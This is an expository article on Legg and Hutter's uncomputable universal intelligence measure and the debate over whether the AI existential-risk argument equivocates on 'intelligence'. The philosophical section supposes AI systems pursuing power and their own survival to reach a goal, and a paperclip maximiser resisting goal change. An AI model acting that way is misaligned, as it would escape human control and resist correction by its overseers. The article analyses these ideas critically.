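# Uncomputable measures of universal intelligence and the arguments that rely on them

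## The argument, the measure and why it cannot be computed

Universal intelligence is a numerical score for how well a system achieves goals across a wide range of situations. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* as a definition of machine intelligence that would cover a person, a fly, a chess program and any future machine. The score, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the sum of the rewards the system would earn in every environment a computer can simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. No algorithm can calculate this sum, however fast the computer, because one part of the formula is provably uncomputable.

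The definition matters to debates about advanced AI because critics say that a well-known argument about the dangers of AI uses the word "intelligence" in more than one sense. This fault is called equivocation, and it means that the conclusion does not follow. For example, it would be equivocation to argue that banks lend money, that a river has two banks, and that a river therefore has two lenders. A word that keeps the same meaning throughout an argument is univocal, and a mathematical definition seems an obvious way to make "intelligence" univocal.

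### Two premises and one word

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard case that AI could cause human extinction as an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

- The singularity claim: people may realistically expect superintelligent AI to arrive, and humans would not be able to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: a system could combine any degree of intelligence with any goals whatever.
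- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently across possible agents. A very clever machine could therefore care only about counting grains of sand. Without this premise, one could hope that a machine clever enough to escape human control would also be wise enough to behave well.

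Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, provided that "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom explains superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon take this to mean a greater amount of human-like intelligence, which they call general intelligence. When Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, however, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is finding good means to an end that somebody or something else has set. Because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, no conclusion follows from combining them. On their view, this remains true even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's mind,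 while the singularity claim is about the whole of it.

Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of intelligence in both premises. If intelligence is general in both, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A person raised to count sand could decide that it isn't worth doing, and they see no reason why a superior intellect could not do the same. If intelligence is instrumental in both, the singularity claim is hard to defend. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games at a superhuman level and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, a chess machine would have to look beyond the game and work out that electricity, computing power and its own survival all help it to win. Müller and Cannon regard this wider view as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why a machine capable of it would not also ask whether chess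 is worth winning. They find no notion of intelligence that is both general enough for the singularity claim and instrumental enough for the orthogonality thesis.

Two months after their paper came out, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that neither premise needs more than instrumental intelligence. He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would have to judge any alternative by that same goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and in most situations it would keep its old goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the first one and promises 10^17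 paperclips if it changes its goal. The first machine agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström generalizes from cases like these. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone identifies one. Müller and Cannon offer candidates, such as the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that the machine can consider this thought. Whether a clever agent accepts it, he says, depends on whether it is true, and it is false if "better" means "better for winning at Go".

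That answer works only if "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, as Häggström acknowledges. Most of his reasoning fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives the combination a probability above zero, which he thinks lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. His answer to the charge of equivocation is serious, but it depends on a contested view about goals and morality.

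### What a remedy would have to provide

Häggström does not dispute that the two premises need a common notion of intelligence, but he thinks they have one. Müller and Cannon worry that whenever someone explains how instrumental intelligence becomes dangerous, the notion widens until it looks general. If both premises are about Υ, which is a single equation, a defender of the argument cannot shift from a narrow sense to a wide one without writing down a different equation.

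Υ is also a natural choice for this purpose. Both papers quote Legg and Hutter's informal starting definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and classify it as instrumental intelligence. But the phrase "a wide range of environments" bears on the chess-program problem, and Müller and Cannon themselves wonder whether AlphaZero is harmless because it lacks that range. A formal version of the definition might be both instrumental and broad.

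Defining intelligence as Υ stops the word from changing meaning during the argument only if the definition holds in every premise, including those added to support other premises. If someone reads the singularity claim as a claim about Υ but supports it by pointing out that AI systems are getting better at exams, "intelligence" has changed its meaning again, one step earlier in the argument.

The measure also has to give the premises truth conditions for real systems, meaning that something definite would make them true or false. "This machine has a higher Υ than any human being" must be true or false of an actual machine. If the definition applied only to mathematical idealisations, the singularity claim would not be about any real machine.

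Finally, there has to be some way to get evidence about Υ, though not necessarily its exact value. Nobody can count the herring in the North Sea, but biologists can still learn something about the size of the stock from catches, only because they have reasons to connect the two. Similarly, anyone who draws a conclusion about Υ from a test result needs a bridge premise, one that links the result to Υ, and grounds for believing it.

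### The formula

Legg and Hutter's equation is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The letter π stands for the agent, any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so a human pressing keys would qualify.

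The letter μ stands for an environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rule that gives out rewards. Like the agent, it is a rule for probabilities, in this case those of the next observation and the next reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Because rewards come from the environment, the same agent can be given a different task by changing the environment. Legg and Hutter remark that the agent's goal is in a sense always the same, to collect as much reward as it can.

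The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment built on fair coin tosses can belong to E, because a program can state that heads has a probability of one half even though it cannot predict the tosses.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. In one of Legg and Hutter's toy environments, the agent has two actions, up and down. In cycle k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The available reward halves each cycle, which keeps the total within the limit. An agent that strictly alternates collects all the available reward, one that always chooses up collects nothing, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin collects half on average.

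The remaining factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of the environment, where K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a complexity of 30 bits about a billionth. Some such weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter choose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

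The weights add up to no more than 1. Bédard (2025) derives this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* from the fact that no complete program is the beginning of another. For any such collection of programs, the quantities 2^(−length) sum to at most 1. Since V never exceeds 1 either, Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why no program computes K

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition fixes a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that acts as the programming language. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has a small K because a short program can print it by looping a trillion times. For a typical string of a trillion coin tosses, no program much shorter than the string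 itself exists. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, but this can still change which of two agents scores higher.

To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter number them in a list that a program can generate. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of its number on the list.

K(x) cannot be found by running all programs, starting with the shortest, and seeing which is the first to print x, because some programs run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell which ones. This rules out only that way of finding K(x), but a separate argument, which Bédard sets out with explicit program lengths, rules out every method.

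Suppose a program M computes K(x) for any string x. We can then use M to build a second program, the searcher, which goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, prints the first string whose complexity is greater than some number B, and stops. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have B bits or fewer, each prints at most one string, and there are infinitely many strings.

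The searcher consists of M, some connecting instructions, and the number B. B takes up about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits when written so that the machine can tell where it ends. Suppose M and the instructions come to one million bits, and B is two million. Writing B then takes about 43 bits, so the whole searcher is roughly 1,000,043 bits long. It prints a string that, according to M, no program of two million bits or fewer can print. But the searcher is itself a program that prints this string, and it is only about half that length. M therefore gives at least one wrong answer, and no correct M exists.

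The argument does not depend on the figure of one million. B grows so much faster than its logarithm that, however long M is, some B is large enough to produce the contradiction. The contradiction is that a program able to compute K could print a string more complex than the program itself.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves a stronger result for a close variant of K. No program can give the correct value for infinitely many strings, even if it gives no answer for the rest. Legg and Hutter conclude that Υ is not computable either, since K appears in every term of their sum.

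### Undefined, unknown and expensive

A function is uncomputable if no single algorithm gives the right value for every input in finite time. In arguments about AI, people can easily mistake this for one of three other objections, which have quite different consequences.

K is uncomputable, but it is defined for every string, so statements about it are not empty. Every string x has at least one program that prints it, if only a program that contains the string word for word. The lengths of these programs are whole numbers, and any nonempty set of non-negative whole numbers has a smallest member, which in this case is K(x). The textbook survey *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) treats K as a total function, one that has a value for every object, in the same passage that proves it uncomputable.

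Bédard makes the point with Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". He counts nineteen syllables in the phrase, so it describes a number that no phrase that short can describe. The proof about K has the same structure, but the contradiction goes away because only algorithms count towards K. "The first string with complexity greater than B" picks out exactly one string, but it is a description, not an algorithm.

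Once the reference machine is fixed, the sum that defines Υ converges to a definite number for each agent. A claim that one agent scores higher than another is therefore true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Υ is assigned to a complete rule for acting on every possible history, so anyone who makes a claim about a physical machine's Υ has to settle what its rule is.

An unknown value is not necessarily uncomputable. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which would mean that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But the answer is trivially computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even though mathematicians cannot say which. Uncomputability is a property of an infinite family of questions taken together, so some individual answers can still be known. Vitányi's example is the Busy Beaver function,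 the longest time that a Turing machine with n internal states can run before it halts. The function is uncomputable and eventually outgrows every computable function, yet in 2020 he could cite exact values for machines with fewer than five states.

K can also be approximated from above. An algorithm can run every program that is not much longer than x for some number of steps and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. With more steps, this estimate falls until it reaches K(x), but nothing in the procedure shows when that has happened. Because a lower K means a higher weight, the weights 2^(−K(μ)) can be approximated from below, by an algorithm that produces better and better lower bounds without ever showing how far off they are.

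Anyone can prove that a string is simple by giving a short program that outputs it, but there is a limit on proving that a string is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed system of axioms has a threshold, and the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Bédard illustrates this by supposing that the threshold for the standard axioms of mathematics is 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above the threshold, but the axioms could not prove this for any of them.

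An uncomputable quantity also differs from one that merely takes too long to compute in practice. Perfect play in chess is far out of reach, but the game has finitely many positions, so a program could examine them all, and the maximum work required can be stated in advance. No such limit can be calculated for K. If one knew the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run, one could wait that long, discard the programs still running, and find K from the rest. But that time grows like the Busy Beaver function, faster than any computable function, so no program can calculate how long to wait.

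Legg and Hutter identify both kinds of obstacle in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which has the highest possible Υ. AIXI is uncomputable because it depends on K. They add that even if K were computable, accurately computing the expected future rewards would be infeasible in practice. Better hardware would make these rewards somewhat easier to estimate, but it would not make K computable.

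## Legg and Hutter's definition taken as it stands

Legg and Hutter point out that nobody can calculate Υ, but they do not regard this as a defect. They offer Υ as a definition of what "intelligence" means, and leave it to later work to test whether, or how far, the word applies to a particular thing. They expect every test of Υ to have flaws that the definition lacks, because a tester can only try an agent in finitely many environments. They would therefore look for better tests rather than change the definition.

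### The comparison with randomness

Their precedent is the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence. An infinite sequence of zeros and ones is random in his sense if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. In practice people check for many, such as too many ones or too many repeated blocks, and a sequence that passes is random only as far as those checks go. If "random" were defined as "passes these hundred checks", anyone who knew the list could construct a sequence that followed a simple pattern but still counted as random.

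Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Bringsjord and Schimanski to call an agent intelligent exactly when it does very well on every recognised intelligence test for humans. They object that a machine built from special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

This part of the analogy is sound, and it bears on the charge of equivocation. A word can have one exact meaning even if no procedure settles every case. If "intelligence" meant a score on the current set of tests, its meaning would change whenever someone revised the set, and anyone who cited results from different years in one argument would be equivocating.

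The analogy is much less helpful with evidence. Randomness tests are useful because statisticians can calculate how often they mislead. There are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million n-bit strings can be compressed by more than 20 bits. If a device produces such a string, either it is not tossing fair coins or something very unlikely has happened. The definition of Υ does not give the probability that an agent that does well in fifty environments will do well in the rest, unless the tester samples environments according to their weights, as Legg and Hutter suggest.

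Randomness is also less sensitive than Υ to the choice of reference machine. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if the complexity of its first n digits never falls more than some fixed number of bits below n. Changing the reference machine may change that number, but not which sequences are random. In Υ, changing an environment's complexity by a few bits multiplies its weight by a factor that can differ between environments, which can reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines are simple.

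### How uncomputable Υ is

The weights 2^(−K(μ)) can be approximated from below, but whether Υ as a whole can be depends on details that are awkward in the 2007 definition. Leike's doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), supervised by Hutter, uses a version of Υ that is easier to handle.

In this version, the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward), and rewards are never negative. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount γ. In what follows, a reward at step 1 counts for a half, at step 2 for a quarter, and so on, so that the discounts add up to 1. The class of environments is wider than Legg and Hutter's. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if the environment may stop at some point and produce nothing more. Written out in full,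 the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · γₖ · r(h) · π(h) · ν(h)

where the sum runs over every environment ν, every step k and every history h of k steps. Here r(h) is the reward at the end of the history, π(h) is the probability that the agent takes the actions in it, and ν(h) is the probability that the environment responds with the percepts in it.

If the agent is computable, a program can calculate γₖ, r(h) and π(h). It can also compute lower bounds that rise toward ν(h) and 2^(−K(ν)). None of these quantities is negative, so the product of the lower bounds is a lower bound on the product. The program can add up these products for the first ten environments and the first ten steps, using ten seconds of computing, then repeat with a hundred of each, and so on. The total never falls, and it converges on Υ(π). This method would fail with negative rewards, because a better estimate of the probability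 of a loss would lower the total.

The table shows how such a run might go for two agents in three environments, using invented program lengths. One agent alternates between up and down, starting with up, and the other always chooses up. "Gift" gives a reward of 1 at every step, "Switch" gives 1 whenever the action differs from the one before, and "Up" gives 1 whenever the agent chooses up.

| Stage | What the program has found so far | Alternating agent | Constant agent |
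|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An 8-bit program for Switch, simulated for 3 steps | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 2 | The same, simulated for 10 steps | 0.0019 | 0 |
| 3 | A 6-bit program for Switch | 0.0078 | 0 |
| 4 | A 5-bit program for Gift, 10 steps | 0.0390 | 0.0312 |
| 5 | A 7-bit program for Up, 10 steps | 0.0442 | 0.0390 |
| 6 | A 5-bit program for Up | 0.0598 | 0.0624 |

At stage 5 the program has confirmed that the alternating agent's Υ exceeds 0.04, and no later result can undo this. In general, if Υ(π) is greater than some number q, the program will confirm this after a finite time. If it isn't, the program runs for ever, and its user can't tell from the run whether a confirmation is still to come.

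If π is a computable agent, no program can produce falling upper bounds that converge on Υ(π) in addition to the lower bounds. Υ(π) is a sum of non-negative parts, one for each history. If a program had such upper bounds on the total, it could subtract the lower bounds on all the other parts to get converging upper bounds on any one part. It could then compute the weighted probability of each history that ends in a positive reward, which is the sum over environments of the history's probability in that environment multiplied by the environment's weight.

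An argument that Leike uses for prediction shows that no procedure can refute every false claim of the form "Υ(π) exceeds q", although some, such as the claim that Υ exceeds 1, are easy to refute. If such a procedure existed, a program could take two percepts that both carry a positive reward and generate an endless sequence of them by always choosing the one that the weighted probability makes less likely. The weighted probability of the sequence so far would shrink towards zero. But some environment would produce exactly this sequence whatever the agent does, and the weighted probability can never fall below that environment's fixed positive weight, which is a contradiction.

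Comparing two agents is harder still. To confirm that A scores higher than B, one needs a number that A's score exceeds and B's does not, but lower bounds can never establish the part about B. In the table, the alternating agent led for five stages and lost its lead at the sixth, when a shorter program for Up was found. It might regain the lead later. If the two scores differ, the lead changes only finitely many times and the agent with the higher score ends up ahead, but nothing shows which change is the last. If the scores are equal, the lead may keep changing forever.

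No other method confirms every true comparison either. If one did, it could also measure the gaps between scores, by comparing an agent B with a mixed agent that tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to act as A or as C. A program could then use the method to choose actions whose expected reward falls short of the best available by a margin that shrinks with each step. That program would be a computable agent that comes close to AIXI, and the argument Leike uses to prove that AIXI is uncomputable rules out such an agent too. He imagines an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what a computable AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own behaviour. Eventually that expectation would drop below the weight of the environment it is in, and doing something else would look more promising. AIXI would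 then act differently from AIXI, which is impossible.

Leike's main results concern the best possible agent after an arbitrary history. He shows that the expected reward is a fraction whose numerator and denominator can both be approximated from below, and that the denominator includes the probability of the history so far. As the two approximations rise, the fraction can rise or fall. He therefore places it one level higher, among the limit computable quantities, for which a program's estimates eventually settle near the right value without any sign of when. Υ avoids the division because it scores an agent from the start, before there is any history.

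### What changes with the 2007 class

Legg and Hutter allow only environments that never stop and whose rewards add up to at most 1, with no discount. The cap on rewards causes little trouble for the lower bounds, since a program can cut off the rewards when the total reaches 1. The requirement that the environment never stop causes more, because a program working through candidate environments cannot determine whether the one it is simulating will hang at step 1,000. If it hangs, the candidate doesn't qualify, and the program has to subtract the rewards it counted for steps 1 to 999. The running total can then fall, so it is no longer a lower bound.

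A program also cannot avoid this by listing all the environments that qualify and no others. Given such a list, one could construct a new environment that, at each step n, always produces a percept that the nth listed environment produces with probability at most two thirds. The new environment would qualify but differ from every environment on the list. So the list that Legg and Hutter use to number their environments has to include candidates that do not qualify.

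The nearest result in Leike's thesis is a proof that, for at least one universal machine, predictions that count only programs whose output never ends are not even limit computable. Υ faces the same obstacle, although the theorem is not about Υ.

A program can still compute lower bounds on Υ for the narrower class. It is easy to prove that many environments never stop, including Legg and Hutter's toy environment that rewards alternation, and the program can count only those proven cases. The bounds may level off short of the true value, because some environments never stop although nobody can prove it. The wider class removes this problem but changes the definition, and the new one might rank some agents differently. Anyone who adopts Υ to keep a single meaning for "intelligence" has to choose one class and use it throughout.

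### Why no general method exists, and what people can still prove

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, generalises Turing's result about halting. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Υ depends only on what the agent does, so if some programs have a Υ above q and others do not, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its Υ exceeds q.

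For the proof, let B be an agent that scores above q, and let p be any program. We can write a new agent that runs p until it halts and then behaves exactly like B. If p halts, the new agent has B's score. If p runs forever, the new agent never acts, and it scores zero if we count silence as zero. An algorithm that could tell which agents score above q would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

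The theorem applies equally to "this program will some day win a game of noughts and crosses", so it doesn't count against Υ in particular. A time limit solves the problem for noughts and crosses, since a tester can watch the program for an hour, but limiting the agent's time doesn't make Υ computable, because the weights are still unknown.

All these results rule out a single method that works for every case, but they allow proofs about particular agents. For instance, AIXI scores strictly higher than every computable agent in Leike's version of Υ, on every reference machine. This follows from his proof, since a computable agent with the top score would fall into the same trap. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then acts as either A or B scores exactly halfway between them, even if nobody knows which of them scores higher.

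Adding up weights can also prove that one agent scores higher than another. Suppose a one-bit program describes an environment that gives full reward if the first action is up and nothing otherwise. Its weight is a half, so an agent that starts with up scores at least a half. All the other environments together weigh at most a half, and some of them never give any reward, so an agent that starts with down scores less than a half. With an ordinary programming language, this method rarely settles which agent scores higher, because any interesting environment takes many more bits to describe and the remaining weight is large enough to reverse the result.

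### The ranking of simple agents

As evidence that Υ matches ordinary judgements, Legg and Hutter rank a series of simple agents.

- The random agent chooses every action with equal probability.
- The basic agent keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it chooses at random.
- The two-step agent does the same, but its table takes account of the last two actions, rewards and observations.
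- The forward-looking agent uses the two-step table to maximise the sum of the next two rewards.

Legg and Hutter hold that Υ increases at each step of this series. They also rank the basic agent above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

Legg and Hutter support the ranking with clear examples. The basic agent cannot learn to alternate, because its table does not record its previous action. Their example for the forward-looking agent is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4), while climbing in cycle k earns nothing but is followed by a slide worth 2^(−k) in the next cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward therefore prefers to rest, but resting for ever earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns 2/3.

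An example shows that one agent does better in one environment, but Υ sums over all environments. Legg and Hutter generalize from the example with phrases such as "in general" and "as we would intuitively expect". They argue that the two-step agent will adapt to any regularity that the basic agent can adapt to, but this ignores how long adapting takes. With two actions, one possible observation and rewards of 0 or 1, the basic agent's table has 2 entries and the two-step agent's has 32. If one action is rewarded and the rewards halve at every step, most of the reward is gone before the larger table is full.

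The alternation example has a similar problem. Its reward is 2^(−k), so no positive reward ever occurs twice. If the two-step agent's table distinguishes situations by their exact rewards, as described, then no situation that includes a positive reward recurs, and the agent has no record to consult just after receiving one.

Even the first step of the ranking has exceptions. An environment can compute which action the basic agent favours and reward only the other one. With two actions, the random agent then collects the reward half the time and the basic agent one time in twenty. Because the basic agent is simple, the program for this environment is short, so the environment gets more weight than a similar one designed against a complicated agent would.

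Leike proved the general result that, for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment favours the first and another favours the second. The environment he constructs reproduces a history at which the two agents diverge, then gives full reward for ever if the agent being tested takes the action that the first agent is more likely to take, and none if it takes any other. So nobody can prove an ordering by showing that one agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. A proof has to show that the environments where the higher-ranked agent does better outweigh those where it does worse, and Legg and Hutter do not attempt this for their series. They say only that the ordering was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine.

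An unnatural choice of reference machine can overturn the ordering of agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that any computable policy, even one that always presses the same button, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine. They give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On such a machine, the version of AIXI designed for an ordinary machine can score close to the minimum.

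Reference machines of this kind can be simple enough that someone could choose one by accident. Leike finds that describing one to an ordinary machine takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, and always pressing the same button is about as simple as a policy can be. He calls these machines unnatural, but there is no precise account of "natural". One could require that a short program translate between the candidate machine and some standard one, but the standard one would then need a justification. The ranking of simple agents is therefore a reasonable conjecture about ordinary programming languages, supported by a few worked examples.

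### Obstacles that would remain if K were computable

Critics often blame everything impractical about Υ on Kolmogorov complexity (K). Legg and Hutter call replacing K the key theoretical challenge in building a test, and propose using Levin complexity or a related measure, the speed prior, instead. The question is which difficulties a computable replacement would remove.

If a program could calculate the weights and their total, the infinite number of environments would no longer be a problem in principle. The program could work through the environments until the remaining weight was below a thousandth, then stop, because the rest could change the score by no more than that. This method doesn't work now because nobody knows how much weight is left. In the table above, the environments found by stage 6 have a combined weight of about 0.08, and the others could have almost none or more than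 ten times as much.

Unlimited time is a separate difficulty that depends on the version of Υ. With the halving discount, all rewards after step 20 together contribute at most a millionth to the value, so a short simulation is enough. The 2007 version has no discount, and an environment's entire reward may be delayed for any length of time. For example, an environment could run some program p and give a reward of 1 at the step where p halts. This environment meets all of Legg and Hutter's conditions, its complexity could be known exactly, and its value to the agent is 1 if p halts and 0 if not. No algorithm can compute that value for every p, so in the 2007 version V(π, μ) is uncomputable in general, regardless of whether K is computable.

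Legg and Hutter left out the discount because they wanted a single definition of intelligence without an adjustable setting. A geometric discount of 0.95 per cycle gives an agent an effective horizon of about 20 cycles, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. They remark that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The discount makes each environment's value computable, but somebody has to decide how much the distant future counts.

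The main obstacle to claims about actual machines concerns π, the complete rule for acting that Υ scores. A program with fixed parameters defines such a rule once someone has specified how it receives observations and rewards and what state it starts from. The lower bounds derived above then apply to that rule, at least in principle. If the developer changes the parameters, the program defines a different π with a different score.

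We have no program that gives a person's action probabilities. An observer sees only the actions. To estimate the probabilities, the observer would have to return the person to the same state and repeat the experiment. Legg and Hutter say that a tester who works through environments in order must be able to reset the agent, or it could learn the order and cheat, but nobody can reset a person. What someone would do after a history of ten billion years is also undefined until somebody stipulates how a dead agent acts. Such stipulations hardly affect the score with the halving discount, but they can in the 2007 version.

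These difficulties affect the singularity claim because it compares machines with humans. Legg and Hutter say that a person should spot and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but they do not know how well a person would do in more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory information. They suggest that humans may not have much more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms, but say this is difficult to know without experiments.

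## Google DeepMind's 2026 report "From AGI to ASI"

Legg and Hutter left open where people stand on their scale. Nineteen years later, they and twelve others co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report on how AI might develop once machines reach human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe this possible development using Υ, which they call the Legg-Hutter score, and distinguish three kinds of system. In rising order of score, these are human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI.

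- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- ASI, or artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task people care about. As a minimum, it beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. (With later technology, the experts might win by building an ASI and handing it the problem.)
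- Universal AI is AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ.

Two of the definitions compare machines with people, and only the third mentions Υ. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless treat the three as parts of one continuum of intelligence, so they don't have to fix exact thresholds. They write that the important thing is that AGI and ASI differ significantly in Υ. They concede that AIXI and Υ are uncomputable, and that their use of the score "is not literal".

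### Which claims need the measure

| Claim | What it requires | Support that the report offers |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI is the upper limit of machine intelligence | The definition of Υ | Proof |
| Every ASI falls short of AIXI | The definition, and that an ASI is computable | Proof |
| An ASI has a much higher Υ than an AGI | An ordering of real systems, and the size of the gap | The informal definitions |
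| Progress in AI is a rise in Υ | An ordering of successive real systems | None; it is a stipulation |
| Υ rises smoothly with computing power | A result about ideal algorithms, and a link from them to real systems | Algorithms that approximate AIXI |
| AI is unlikely to stall at human level | Nothing about Υ | Copying, speed, scaling trends |

The first two claims are true because AIXI has the highest possible Υ by definition, and Leike's proof implies that every computable agent scores strictly lower. But there is a different AIXI for each reference machine and each discount, so the continuum has a definite endpoint only after both are chosen, and Genewein and colleagues discuss these choices without making them.

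The upper limit is also a poor guide to the systems below it. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with chess. No ASI will ever play provably perfect chess, because that would take an impossibly large search, but programs with good heuristics already play very strongly.

Because AIXI learns from scratch, Genewein and colleagues think it should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, judged over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with a trained language model. Υ can score either, but the two are different rules for acting and have different scores, and people who worry about losing control of a machine usually mean the trained model. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI would eventually beat any specialised algorithm on a broad enough set of tasks if it had seen the same training data. That comparison starts in the middle of the agents' histories,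 whereas Υ scores them from the start.

The next two claims in the table require an ordering of real systems. An ASI beats an AGI at nearly every task people care about, but it may not have the higher Υ, because Υ may give those tasks almost no weight. Suppose there are a million such tasks, and describing each takes at least 1,000 bits. Together they weigh at most about 10^(−295), while a single 20-bit environment weighs about a millionth. If the AGI earned a billionth more reward than the ASI in that environment, this would outweigh a perfect performance by the ASI on all million tasks. A system that is better at everything people do is probably better at simple patterns too, but that is an additional premise about how abilities correlate, and it needs evidence.

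Most of the report's case for ASI rests on other evidence. Developers can copy a program exactly, run it faster and run millions of instances at once. Prediction error and test scores have often followed regular curves as models, data and computing power have grown, so researchers can extrapolate from them. Genewein and colleagues note that such extrapolations have also failed.

Genewein and colleagues partly connect these curves to Υ. Developers train a language model to assign high probability to whatever comes next in a text, and a better predictor is also a better compressor. AIXI contains an ideal predictor, and recent theoretical work suggests that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Training larger models on more text might therefore approximate part of AIXI. But text on the internet is not a sample of all computable environments, so a lower prediction error on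 it does not definitely mean higher reward in other environments. An agent also has to plan, and it is an open question how far present systems do this in the way the theory requires. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

### Approximating AIXI and estimating Υ

Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues write that these algorithms "suggest that the universal intelligence measure is a continuous score". If "continuous" means only that every score between two agents' scores is possible, we don't need the algorithms to show it, because choosing between the two agents with a weighted coin can give any score in between. The more interesting claim is that Υ rises gradually with computing power, which the researchers say holds "given ideal algorithms".

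A simple approximation runs candidate environments for a limited time, weights each by the shortest program found so far, and takes the action that looks best. Hutter's earlier work *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that such an algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's, but that we can never be sure whether they have.

Convergence allows for setbacks. Suppose that only two environments matter. "Up" gives full reward if the first action is up, and "Down" gives full reward if it is down. Their shortest programs have 5 and 6 bits, respectively. The table shows what might happen as the algorithm gets more time.

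| Time | Shortest program found for Up | Shortest program found for Down | Action chosen | Proven lower bound on score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 8 bits | 10 bits | Up | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| More | 8 bits | 6 bits | Down | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Most | 5 bits | 6 bits | Up | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The lower bound rises every time, so in one sense the algorithm keeps improving. But the true score halves before it recovers, and both columns move in jumps. A better algorithm might avoid the setback, but convergence alone doesn't imply that the score rises smoothly.

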